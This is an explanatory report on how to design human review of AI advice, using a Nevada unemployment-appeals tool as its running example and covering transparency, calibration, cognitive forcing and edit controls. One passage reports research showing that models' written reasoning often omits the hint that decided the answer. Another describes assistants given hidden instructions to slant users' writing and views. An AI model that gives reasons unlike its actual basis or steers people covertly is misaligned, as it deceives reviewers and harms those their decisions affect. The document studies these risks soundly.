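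The percentages were poorly calibrated, which may be part of the reason. Confidence is well calibrated if advice shown with 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time.

| Difficulty | Turn recommendations | Displayed confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | about 58% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | about 73% |
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |

Taking the middle of each range, the average gap between displayed confidence and actual accuracy is about 10 percentage points. More importantly, displayed confidence varied by only 15 points, while actual accuracy varied by more than 40. A student had little reason to treat 67% very differently from 77%, although the advice was right only slightly more than half the time in one case and always right in the other.

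Pharmer and colleagues had more success with a simple explanation before the task. They told 72 students that the aid accounted for the rules for avoiding collisions, including the rule that favours turning right. When the aid correctly advised a left turn, the students followed it 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment whose aid ignored the rules. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time instead of 85%. Improving responses to both correct and wrong advice is unusual in this literature. However, the comparison is between separate experiments with different versions of the aid, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

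Confidence also reflects only the evidence the system has processed. If the Nevada tool did not process the claimant's letter to her supervisor, it could assign high confidence to a ruling that the letter would show to be wrong. A high-confidence label would then discourage the referee from checking a case that needed it.

### Reliable advice and optional detail

The more often advice is right, the less reason people have to check it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) examined whether transparency protects against the resulting misuse. They divided 193 people into four groups. Each group used an automated adviser, the Recommender, that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions and had a display with either medium or high transparency. The medium-transparency display showed the Recommender's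 final scores, and the high-transparency display also showed how it had calculated them.

Participants had to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. They scored a hit only if they accepted correct advice and also judged the information's accuracy correctly. This makes it less likely that a high score came from accepting advice without examining it.

The high-transparency groups scored hits on 94% of the relevant missions, compared with 88% for the medium groups, and took 13.5 seconds per correct decision instead of 18.0. People using the medium display scored fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference with the high-transparency display. Seeing the calculation evidently let people recognise good advice from a system that often made mistakes.

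The high-transparency display did not help people reject wrong advice from the more reliable Recommender. They rejected 65% of it, compared with 67% with the medium display. With the high-transparency display and the less reliable Recommender, people rejected 76% of wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the calculation less closely once the Recommender had proved dependable, though they did not track where participants looked. The 65% is also imprecise, because the more reliable Recommender was right 90% of the time and each person saw at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions.

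This result is awkward for Nevada, whose contract requires the tool to be right nine times out of ten. Detailed reasons may help referees most while the tool is unreliable and they are checking its advice anyway. As the tool improves, they may stop reading the reasons, and the remaining errors will then be harder to catch.

People might read the details more carefully if they asked for them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 161 students. In one block of missions, participants could choose between the low and high displays for each mission. They chose the high display on 41% of missions on average, and about a fifth of them never chose it.

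In the first experiment, participants rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. Missions for which they chose the high display had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes made no significant difference to their choice. Participants chose the high display on 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and on 37% of the rest.

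Choosing the level of detail did not improve accuracy in either experiment. But the fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve overall sensitivity either, so a benefit from choosing it would have been hard to detect. The researchers then pooled six of the group's experiments, including these two. On average, high transparency improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, and reduced workload. Sensitivity again improved because participants accepted more correct advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the advice.

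A "Show reasons" link keeps the screen tidy, but many reviewers will not open it, and they may be no more likely to open it when a mistake would cause serious harm. The software could show the reasons by default for a ruling that would cut off someone's income.

Telling people to be careful was no more effective. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), when participants in the same kind of vehicle task had inappropriate trust, they received a prompt to take their time and check the display. The prompts did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but higher transparency did.

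### Why the reviews disagree

Results vary much more outside the vehicle task. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many experiments) by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

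Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She identified 46 suitable experiments and sorted them by how much information the displays added, so that she combined only comparable ones. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she reports one such analysis of ten studies, which could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. There may still be a benefit that the ten studies were too few or too varied to confirm. She also notes in her presentation that many experiments reported their data incompletely and that she had not yet assessed publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

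Her analysis also addresses a question that matters more to a designer than the average does: what would happen in a new system? If M is the average effect across studies, SE its standard error and τ the standard deviation of the true effects from one setting to another, a new setting's true effect should usually fall within

M ± t√(τ² + SE²)

As an invented example, suppose ten studies show an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, with an SE of 0.12 and a τ of 0.4. The confidence interval is roughly 0.06 to 0.54, so the average is clearly above zero. But with t at about 2.3, the 95% range for a new system runs from about −0.66 to 1.26, so the same display could do serious harm in one workplace and a lot of good in another. A positive average therefore would not be enough to decide whether to add reasons to the Nevada tool.

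Some experiments did find harm. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also with uninhabited vehicles, in which greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and less sensitive to whether the advice was right.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found that displays showing an automated system's state and reasons also increased aviators' workload. They asked 24 US Army aviators to do four cockpit-like tasks at once: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and manage fuel. The system could take over a task when the workload became too high or give one back when it became too low. Without the displays, the aviators understood the situation better and were better at anticipating what would happen next. The team recommends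 hiding the details by default in this setting and showing them selectively or on request.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, help to explain such differences. They reviewed 17 experiments and grouped them by what the person had to do.

| Person's role | Experiments | Effect of transparency |
|---|---|---|
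| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions with no extra workload, but mixed results for speed |
| Supervise and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance, with less workload in several experiments |
| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear, partly because few experiments measured performance |

Where the information appeared also mattered. In two experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, with some of this information next to the components on the main screens. The operators reported less workload and responded faster. In a third experiment, separate screens described an automated system that ran the whole plant. These screens brought no benefit, and the operators detected fewer deviations. The third experiment also used a different type of automation, so the layout may not be the only cause of the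 difference.

These results suggest that transparency helps when it replaces work the reviewer would otherwise have to do. In the vehicle task, participants made a single decision, and the graph replaced the mental arithmetic. The aviators already had four tasks, and the explanation gave them more to read. A referee who considers one recommendation at a time is more like the students than the aviators. Links beside each finding would replace a search through the hearing record, but a separate panel of general commentary would only add to the reading.

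Expertise is another difference, and there is little evidence about it. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used people without expertise in the task, and only four used experts. An experienced referee may notice a missing document that a student would overlook, or may have less patience for explanations of familiar law.

### Reasons written by language models

The graph in the vehicle task displays the calculation that produced the recommendation, including its mistakes. A language model that drafts a ruling can also write reasons for it, but it generates them as text, like the rest of the draft. These reasons may be persuasive and even legally correct without describing what led to the recommendation.

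*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models that write out their reasoning mention a hint that changed their answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that detailed reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

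For a referee, a comparable hint might be a note in which the employer calls the claimant unreliable. The draft could be based on that note but give only neutral legal reasons. A language model's written reasons therefore do not fully meet Level 2 of Chen and colleagues' transparency model, which assumes that a display reveals the system's actual reasoning. The referee can still treat them as an argument to check against the evidence.

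Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

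Explanations have an effect similar to the agreement bias in the vehicle task, but sources let people check the AI's claims. Sources help only if the reviewer can quickly compare them with the claim, so a link in a draft ruling should open the hearing record at the relevant passage. A link also doesn't prove that the claim is correct. In Nevada's tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law, and a link to the wrong statute would have looked as authoritative as a link to the right one.

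Contradictions can also help the referee find errors. If a draft says in one paragraph that the claimant never complained and in another that she complained twice, the referee knows to check whether she did. A tool that removes such conflicts before showing the draft would make it more pleasant to read but might remove the clearest sign of an error. The software could instead compare several drafts of the same ruling and show where their findings differ.

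Longer explanations can also make people trust AI answers too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

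That last result is more encouraging than the vehicle experiment with confidence labels, but the starting points were different. The students already had a fairly informative display and knew that the Recommender made mistakes. A fluent explanation, however, can make every answer sound equally certain, so expressing doubt in the right places gives readers information that the usual style hides.

Showing users which parts of an AI's output they are likely to edit can be more helpful than showing the model's internal confidence. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of highlighting doubtful parts of AI-written code with no highlighting. One marked the tokens the model had been least likely to generate, and the other marked the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit, according to a separate prediction. Among 30 programmers,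 highlights based on likely edits led to faster work and more targeted changes, while highlights based on the model's own probabilities brought no benefit.

A word's probability measures how predictable it was, not whether the statement is true. In a sentence about the claimant's job, a model might split the probability between "left" and "quit", so either word would have a low probability even though both are correct. It might also produce a familiar but irrelevant statute number with high probability. Highlighting low-probability words would then draw the referee's attention to a harmless verb and leave the false citation unmarked.

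Predicting edits avoids part of this problem, but software trained on past edits can only learn from errors that people noticed. If referees have always overlooked missing documents, the software will not learn to highlight the findings that depend on them.

An agency that wants to display confidence figures should first test them on decided cases. It could group old appeals by the confidence the tool assigned and count how many recommendations in each group were right. A tool that is right 90% of the time and displays "90% confident" on every draft is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't help the referee find the 10% of drafts that are wrong. Separate figures for the choice of law, the findings of fact and the final recommendation would be more useful, as long as errors are more common where the figures are low.

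## When to show AI advice, and how to reveal its influence

A confidence figure usually appears next to the recommendation it describes. If a referee sees "deny" with 80% confidence, the recommendation may affect how they read the testimony before they consider whether 80% is high enough, and the signed ruling won't show whether it did. Designers can reduce this influence by choosing when to show the advice, and can reveal it by recording what reviewers think before they see the advice.

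### Six ways an AI can shape a signed decision

An AI can influence a ruling long before it recommends anything, and some of that influence leaves no AI-written text to highlight. The decision record needs a separate entry for each kind of influence.

| What the AI does | How it can affect the ruling | What the record could store |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which cases appear | An appeal that it screens out never reaches a referee | The selection rule and a list of the cases left out |
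| Ranks the cases | Referees may give the first appeals more time than the last | The case's position and the reason for it |
| Summarises the evidence | A letter missing from the summary may play no part in the decision | The documents used, the documents left out, and the originals the referee opened |
| Pre-fills a value | A wrong date survives because nobody changes it | The AI's value, the final value, and whether the referee confirmed it or left it alone |
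| Drafts the reasons | The draft settles which question the ruling answers | The original draft beside the signed text |
| Recommends an outcome | The referee may need less evidence to agree than to disagree | The recommendation, the time the referee first saw it, and any earlier judgement |

A single "AI used" box on the ruling would not show whether the AI put the appeals in order or decided them. The Nevada tool reviews the hearing record, drafts the reasons and recommends an outcome, so a ruling made with it would need at least three separate entries.

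Choosing which cases people review can amount to recommending an outcome. If software sends reviewers only the claims it flags as suspicious, they know what the AI concluded about a claim before they read it. Mixing in some randomly chosen claims, without marking them, would weaken that signal and show how many bad claims the software misses.

### Slanted suggestions that writers do not notice

Designers cannot rely on reviewers to report these influences, because people often fail to notice them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest used an assistant that continued their sentences and had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media. It ran on GPT-3, now a very old model.

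People tended towards the assistant's view both in their posts and in a later survey. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing also leaned towards the assistant's side, so haste does not fully explain the result.

Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant recognised its suggestions as unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. A referee may therefore be least likely to notice a slanted draft when it matches their own first impression.

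Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for an explanation in the logs of 1,291 of these sessions and interviewed 19 other people, who watched replays of their own writing. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what to say, so the writers judged whether they agreed with the AI's idea instead of developing their own. Most felt in control because they could delete anything. One realised they had strayed from a neutral position but did not mind, because they could have taken it back.

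In the logs, the odds of someone writing about a topic such as addiction were about four times as high if they had seen a suggestion about it, and still 1.65 times as high when counting only words that people typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone who raised addiction first would then have seen suggestions about it. But they fit the interviews, in which some people described building on the AI's idea in their own words or arguing against it.

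A larger follow-up, with more than 2,500 people across two experiments, covered questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of participants with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

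Bias in an AI writing tool does not always carry over to what people write with it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, describes earlier findings as mixed. In one experiment it reviews, people kept writing stereotyped stories even when the AI suggested single words that went against the stereotype. A one-word suggestion may be too small to change a story's direction.

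The opinion experiments used assistants that were deliberately one-sided, and a referee has evidence and legal tests that someone writing about social media does not. The size of the shift may therefore be different for a referee. The lack of awareness is still a problem, because a referee could sincerely deny that the draft influenced them and be wrong.

### Whether warnings help

In the follow-up, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither message reduced the shift, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

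A more pointed warning had more effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). Each of the 2,144 US participants held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, and discussed it with ChatGPT. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read a strong message that the chatbot was biased against their own political party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The people who read this message also wrote more and argued back more.

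The two experiments differ in several ways, including the use of a chat instead of autocomplete and the appeal to party loyalty. The more important difference for reviewers is that ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful while arguing for the economists' view. The warning therefore made people resist a correction. It made them less willing to accept what the AI told them, but there is no evidence that it helped them tell good arguments from bad ones. A banner reading "AI drafts may be biased" could have the same effect on a referee, or none.

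Changing where and when suggestions appear may work better than asking people to discount an influence they do not notice. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and putting suggestions that could change the argument in a sidebar, ideally with alternatives. They did not test this layout. In a ruling, for example, the software might finish the phrase "filed a timely appeal" at the cursor but propose reasons the claimant lacked good cause only on request.

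### Four workflows for the same case

The timing of a full recommendation matters for the same reason. The table compares four possible sequences.

| Workflow | Steps | What the record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The reviewer reads the recommendation, checks it against the evidence, and accepts or overrides it | The advice and the final decision |
| Own judgement first | The reviewer reads the evidence and enters an outcome. The software stores it and reveals the recommendation. The reviewer then keeps or changes the outcome | The first judgement, the advice and the final decision |
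| Advice on request | The reviewer reads the evidence, can click to see the recommendation, and decides | Whether and when the reviewer asked for advice |
| Evidence without a recommendation | The AI sets out the evidence for and against each outcome. The reviewer explores it and decides | What the AI displayed and what the reviewer opened |

For the claimant who left her job over faulty wiring, a screen that puts advice first would open with the recommendation "deny" and the draft reasons. A screen that puts the referee's own judgement first would require a choice of "approve", "deny" or "modify" before the draft appeared. A screen without a recommendation might show her testimony about reporting the wiring next to the employer's denial and leave the referee to decide between them.

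Only the second workflow routinely records a change of mind. The fourth removes the AI's answer but not all of its influence, because the AI still selects and arranges the evidence. A one-sided selection could sway the referee as much as a recommendation to deny.

### Decisions with and without a recommendation

The vehicle experiments described earlier always combined detailed displays with a recommendation, so they could not show which of the two helped. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested their effects separately. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without. A third of the students saw only the map and basic data, while the others also saw the system's calculations in medium or high detail. The recommendation was correct in 82.5% of the missions that included one.

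| | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Time for a correct decision | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Judged correctly whether the system's information was accurate | 93% | 94% |
| Usability rating (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 58.5 |

The last two rows cover only the students who saw the calculations. Recommendations made these students faster and more accurate, and the students and the system together did better than either did alone. The students became worse at noticing faulty information by about one mission in 100, a small but statistically significant drop.

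It might be larger in ordinary work, for example when a referee only has to sign a draft and isn't asked whether the information in it is accurate. The students who saw the calculations had to answer that question after every mission and received feedback on their answer, which gave them a reason to check the calculations even when a recommendation was available.

Gegoff and colleagues found that the calculations improved students' accuracy only alongside a recommendation, although they had expected the calculations to help most when students had to decide for themselves. Without a recommendation, the calculations brought no significant gain in accuracy, slowed correct decisions and made the work more demanding. If only the recommendation were removed from the Nevada tool, the remaining information might therefore just give referees more to read.

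A screen designed from the start for weighing alternatives could work better. In Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, one group explored evidence for and against a theme without receiving a recommendation. This group's threshold for declaring a theme present did not differ significantly from that of people working without AI, whereas recommendations lowered it. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold further between the training and test rounds. Participants who knew more about the task were more accurate, but recommendations shifted their threshold just as much.

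People who saw no recommendation kept an independent threshold, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate overall. A lower threshold can also be an improvement. People working without AI were very reluctant to declare a theme present, with a c of about 1.16. If themes are present half the time and both kinds of error matter equally, the best c is 0, so the recommendations moved people in the right direction. The case for withholding advice is stronger when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, such as wrongly cutting off someone's income.

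### The degree of automation

In human-factors research, the degree of automation is how much of a task the machine performs. It rises when the machine takes on a later stage of the task, such as selecting a decision as well as analysing information, or does more within a stage. Across 18 experiments, a higher degree of automation generally went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over.

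Rank correlation measures the strength of these links on a scale from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) to +1 (both always rise together). It was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. People also tended to be less aware of the situation when the degree of automation was higher, although results varied widely.

The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting or carrying out actions. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence.

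A screen that recommends "deny" goes beyond analysis, unlike one that only organises testimony. That distinction is consistent with the benefit Gegoff and colleagues found, because their students occasionally received wrong advice but did not lose the system completely. In Nevada, a complete loss would be a week in which the tool was unavailable and referees used to editing drafts had to write rulings from scratch. Occasionally writing a ruling without the tool would keep them in practice.

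### Cognitive forcing

Asking people for their own judgement first and showing advice only on request are examples of cognitive forcing, or designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using pictures of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting substitute with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

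Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs: entering their own answer first, clicking to see the suggestion, or waiting 30 seconds for it. The results cover 199 people.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
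| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would use the system frequently (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI, but when the AI was wrong, people who used a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI.

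People handled wrong advice better with forcing, but total accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, the share of people who found the right ingredient fell from roughly 72% with immediate advice to 67% with forcing. Many of the displays in earlier sections also reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first answer over simply delaying the advice.

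People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, but were not significantly less willing to use them. Most of the improvement went to people who enjoy demanding thinking, who were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice. A workplace that introduced forcing for everyone might therefore annoy the reviewers it helps most.

Reviewers of longer AI outputs need a different kind of prompt, because they cannot easily write their own report before reading the AI's. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written drafts and the plans the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important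 step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the question about a failed step was more helpful. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that people handled wrong advice worst when using the designs they liked and trusted most. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between such prompts.

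The software could prompt the Nevada referee to identify the draft's assumption about the wiring. That assumption is that the claimant never reported it, which leads the referee directly to the testimony that would overturn the ruling. Referees would probably treat the question as a formality if it appeared in every case, so the software could show it only for findings that decide the outcome.

### What a stored first judgement reveals

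Asking a reviewer for a judgement before showing the advice also lets an organisation measure how the reviewer responds when the two conflict. Two proportions summarise this response.

**Relative AI reliance** is the share of initially wrong judgements that the reviewer corrects when the AI is right:

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected ÷ all wrong first judgements where the AI was right

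**Relative self-reliance** is the share of initially right judgements that the reviewer keeps when the AI is wrong:

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept ÷ all right first judgements where the AI was wrong

Suppose a referee tests the tool on 100 old appeals with known answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only outcomes are "approve" and "deny".

| First judgement | AI advice | Appeals | Final decision |
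|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | All 60 right |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 corrected, 8 still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 kept, 3 changed to the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | All 10 wrong |

Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. The referee gets 79 appeals right with the AI's advice, compared with 70 alone. The AI alone would have got 80 right, and someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have got 90.

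If the referee had seen the advice before judging, the log would contain only 85 acceptances and 15 overrides. The stored judgements show that in 70 of the 85 acceptances, the referee had already reached the AI's answer. In the other 15 acceptances, the AI changed the outcome, for the better 12 times and for the worse three times. The record for those 15 rulings should state that the referee changed their mind after seeing the advice.

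The two shares also exclude cases where the referee and the AI already agreed. In this example, the referee accepts 90% of all right advice, but that figure is inflated by the 60 appeals where the referee already had the right answer. The pooled results from Berger and colleagues in the first section, 34% and 80%, counted only disagreements, so they correspond closely to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

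As the first section showed, review reduces errors only if the reviewer avoids more AI errors than they introduce. Here the referee avoids seven AI errors but rejects eight of the AI's corrections, and so decides one fewer appeal correctly than the AI.

Small samples are an even bigger problem for relative self-reliance than for the correct rejection rate, because relative self-reliance counts only the AI errors on which the reviewer's first judgement was right. If the reviewer keeps the right answer in seven of ten such appeals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

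### When the first judgement is not independent

A person's first judgement reveals the AI's full influence only if the AI has not already shaped it. A referee who reads an AI summary and then enters "deny" may be repeating what the summary implied. The stored judgement would then match the AI's advice, and the referee would appear to have reached it independently.

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants rated how ready the AI's work was before and after the forcing prompt, but they had already seen the plan and draft before the first rating. The difference between the ratings therefore shows the effect of the prompt, not the effect of the AI. A decision record should list everything from the AI that was on screen before the first judgement.

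Writing down an answer can also make people more attached to it. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task, to avoid this effect. If this happened to the referee in the example, relative self-reliance might rise from 70% to 90% while relative AI reliance fell from 60% to 50%. The referee would keep two more right answers and miss two more corrections, leaving the total at 79. The change would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did more harm than refusing right advice.

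An organisation can avoid both problems by withholding the AI's help from a random sample of cases. If referees deny 40% of appeals with the tool and 30% without it, the tool raises denials by about ten percentage points, give or take chance variation. This comparison includes influence that nobody noticed, such as the effect of summaries, but it cannot show which rulings the tool changed. Withholding the tool would also make some claimants wait longer for a decision.

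### Time and token answers

The time needed for a first judgement depends on how much the reviewer already knows. A Nevada referee has just held the hearing, so choosing a provisional outcome and naming the testimony that supports it might take two minutes. That would add 7% to a 30-minute review and 20% to a 10-minute one. A reviewer who receives only a written file would have to read it properly first, which could take up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

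AI can save less time than it appears to. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only 7.5% sooner, because they spent time reading and judging suggestions. An agency that plans for the full apparent saving will leave its reviewers little time to form their own judgement first.

Under that pressure, people may enter a token answer just to reveal the advice. Buçinca and colleagues did not examine this risk. Suppose a referee always enters "approve" and then accepts whatever the AI recommends. If half of 100 appeals deserve approval and the AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds of appeal, the record will contain 40 wrong first judgements that the AI corrected and 10 right ones that the referee abandoned. Relative AI reliance will be 100% and relative self-reliance 0%.

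The zero would identify this referee only after someone established which decisions were right. Until then, the tool would appear in the log to have repeatedly improved on human judgement, and a manager could use those corrections to argue for less review. Measuring the accuracy of the referee's first answers on old appeals would reveal the problem sooner, because token answers are right only as often as guesses.

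Requiring referees to give a short reason with a link to the relevant testimony makes a token answer harder to give, but it adds time to every case. An agency could instead ask for first judgements only in a random sample of appeals and in all appeals where a wrong ruling would do serious harm. In these cases, the referee should not know what the tool recommends before making a first judgement, so the software has to withhold the draft, the summary and any ranking that would reveal the recommendation.

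## Controls for accepting, editing, rejecting and restoring

The referee needs to be able to accept, edit or reject the Nevada tool's draft, and to undo any of those choices. An AI suggestion can pass through six states. Each state needs its own entry in the record, and most also need a control and a mark that shows the next reader what happened.

| State | Control | What the software records | Mark afterwards |
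|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | None | The suggestion, the time, and what the field or passage contained before | "AI suggestion", separate from the saved text |
| Previewed | "Compare" | That the reviewer opened the comparison | Old and new wording side by side, with nothing saved yet |
| Accepted | "Accept", for all or part | Who accepted which part, and when | "AI, accepted by referee" |
| Edited | Typing | The AI's version and the reviewer's version | "AI, edited by referee" |
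| Rejected | "Reject" | The suggestion and who turned it down | None in the text, but an entry in the history |
| Reversed | "Undo" or "Restore" | The version that came back and the one it replaced | The mark of the restored version |

Many screens do not distinguish a value that the reviewer accepted from one that nobody examined, which makes the review look more thorough than it was. Many also group unanswered suggestions with rejected ones, which inflates the override rate with suggestions that the reviewer may not have seen.

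A reversal should add an entry to the record without deleting the earlier ones. Otherwise a referee who accepted the AI's suggestion to "deny" and then undid it would appear never to have agreed with the AI.

### IBM's form field

A design system is a library of interface parts, such as buttons and form fields, with rules for using them. IBM publishes one called Carbon. Its extension for AI features, which Carbon Design System's *Carbon for AI* introduces, covers several of the six states. Suppose the Nevada tool used it to fill in the claimant's last day at work, and the AI's answer was 3 March. Carbon Design System's *AI label* sets out what would happen:

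1. The field shows "3 March" with a coloured glow. At its right-hand end is a small "AI" button, the AI label.
2. Clicking the label opens a panel that explains the value. The recommended template has space for an overview, supporting details, resources and further actions, so the panel could link to the employer's letter.
3. If the referee types a different date, the glow disappears and a "revert" button replaces the label.
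4. Clicking "revert" brings back 3 March, the glow and the label.

These controls also work from the keyboard. The Tab key moves first to the field and then to the label. Enter or Space opens and closes the panel, and Esc closes it. According to Carbon Design System, if the referee clears the AI's date with the Delete key, the label turns into the revert button. Each AI value adds a Tab stop, so a form with 20 of them takes 20 more key presses to tab through.

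The field has no "accept" button, so a date that the referee checked against the letter keeps the same glow as one they never looked at, and a supervisor cannot tell them apart. Editing a field removes the glow, as if no AI had been involved. Someone who corrects one digit of a reference number removes the glow from the whole number, including the digits that nobody checked.

Restoring the AI's value is also easier than restoring the user's. Carbon has a rule that users should always be able to return to the AI's original suggestion, but no matching rule for the user's own value. If the referee replaces the AI's date of 3 March with 12 March and then clicks "revert" to see the AI's date again, they may have to remember and retype their own. This is a small nuisance for a date, but having to retype a paragraph of reasons could be enough to make a tired referee settle for the AI's version.

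A fairer control would list every earlier value with its source, for example "AI: 3 March", "Referee: 12 March" and "Claim form: 10 March", and let the user restore any of them with one click. The software already has to store the AI's value for the revert button, so storing the others would take little extra work.

### How other design systems handle conflict

Under the "Human First" principle in the guidelines of SAP, a business software company, the system may fill empty fields with recommendations but may not overwrite a user's input without approval. Users should also be able to compare their own entry with the AI's. Carbon's revert button does not include this comparison.

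In SAP's *AI Input Assistance*, a user who tries to save a form with unaccepted recommendations can either reject them all and save, or continue editing. This keeps unanswered suggestions out of the saved record. However, rejecting everything at once can discard good suggestions, and if a required field is then empty, the software blocks the save.

According to SAP's *AI Notice*, the notice "Created with AI" means that some or all of the content came from AI. SAP tells designers of web applications not to hide it. The notice would still be accurate after a referee edited the text, but it wouldn't show which words the referee had changed. Designers can add "Verify before use" for high-risk or irreversible uses.

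The UK intelligence agencies' guidance, the Intelligence Community Design System's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)*, says AI actions should be reversible, with a button such as "Undo" or "Revert changes". It also suggests putting undo in a toast, a small message that disappears after a few seconds. A toast suits a change whose effect is obvious at once, but a referee who finds a wrong date ten minutes later needs an undo control that is still available.

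Other published guidance concentrates on marking. Amazon's *Generative AI output label* (2024), part of its Cloudscape Design System, recommends putting "Generated by AI" once at the head of a group, not on every item. *Design language*, part of Red Hat's PatternFly, requires an icon with text and forbids special colours for AI features. Neither covers what should happen to the mark when someone edits the content.

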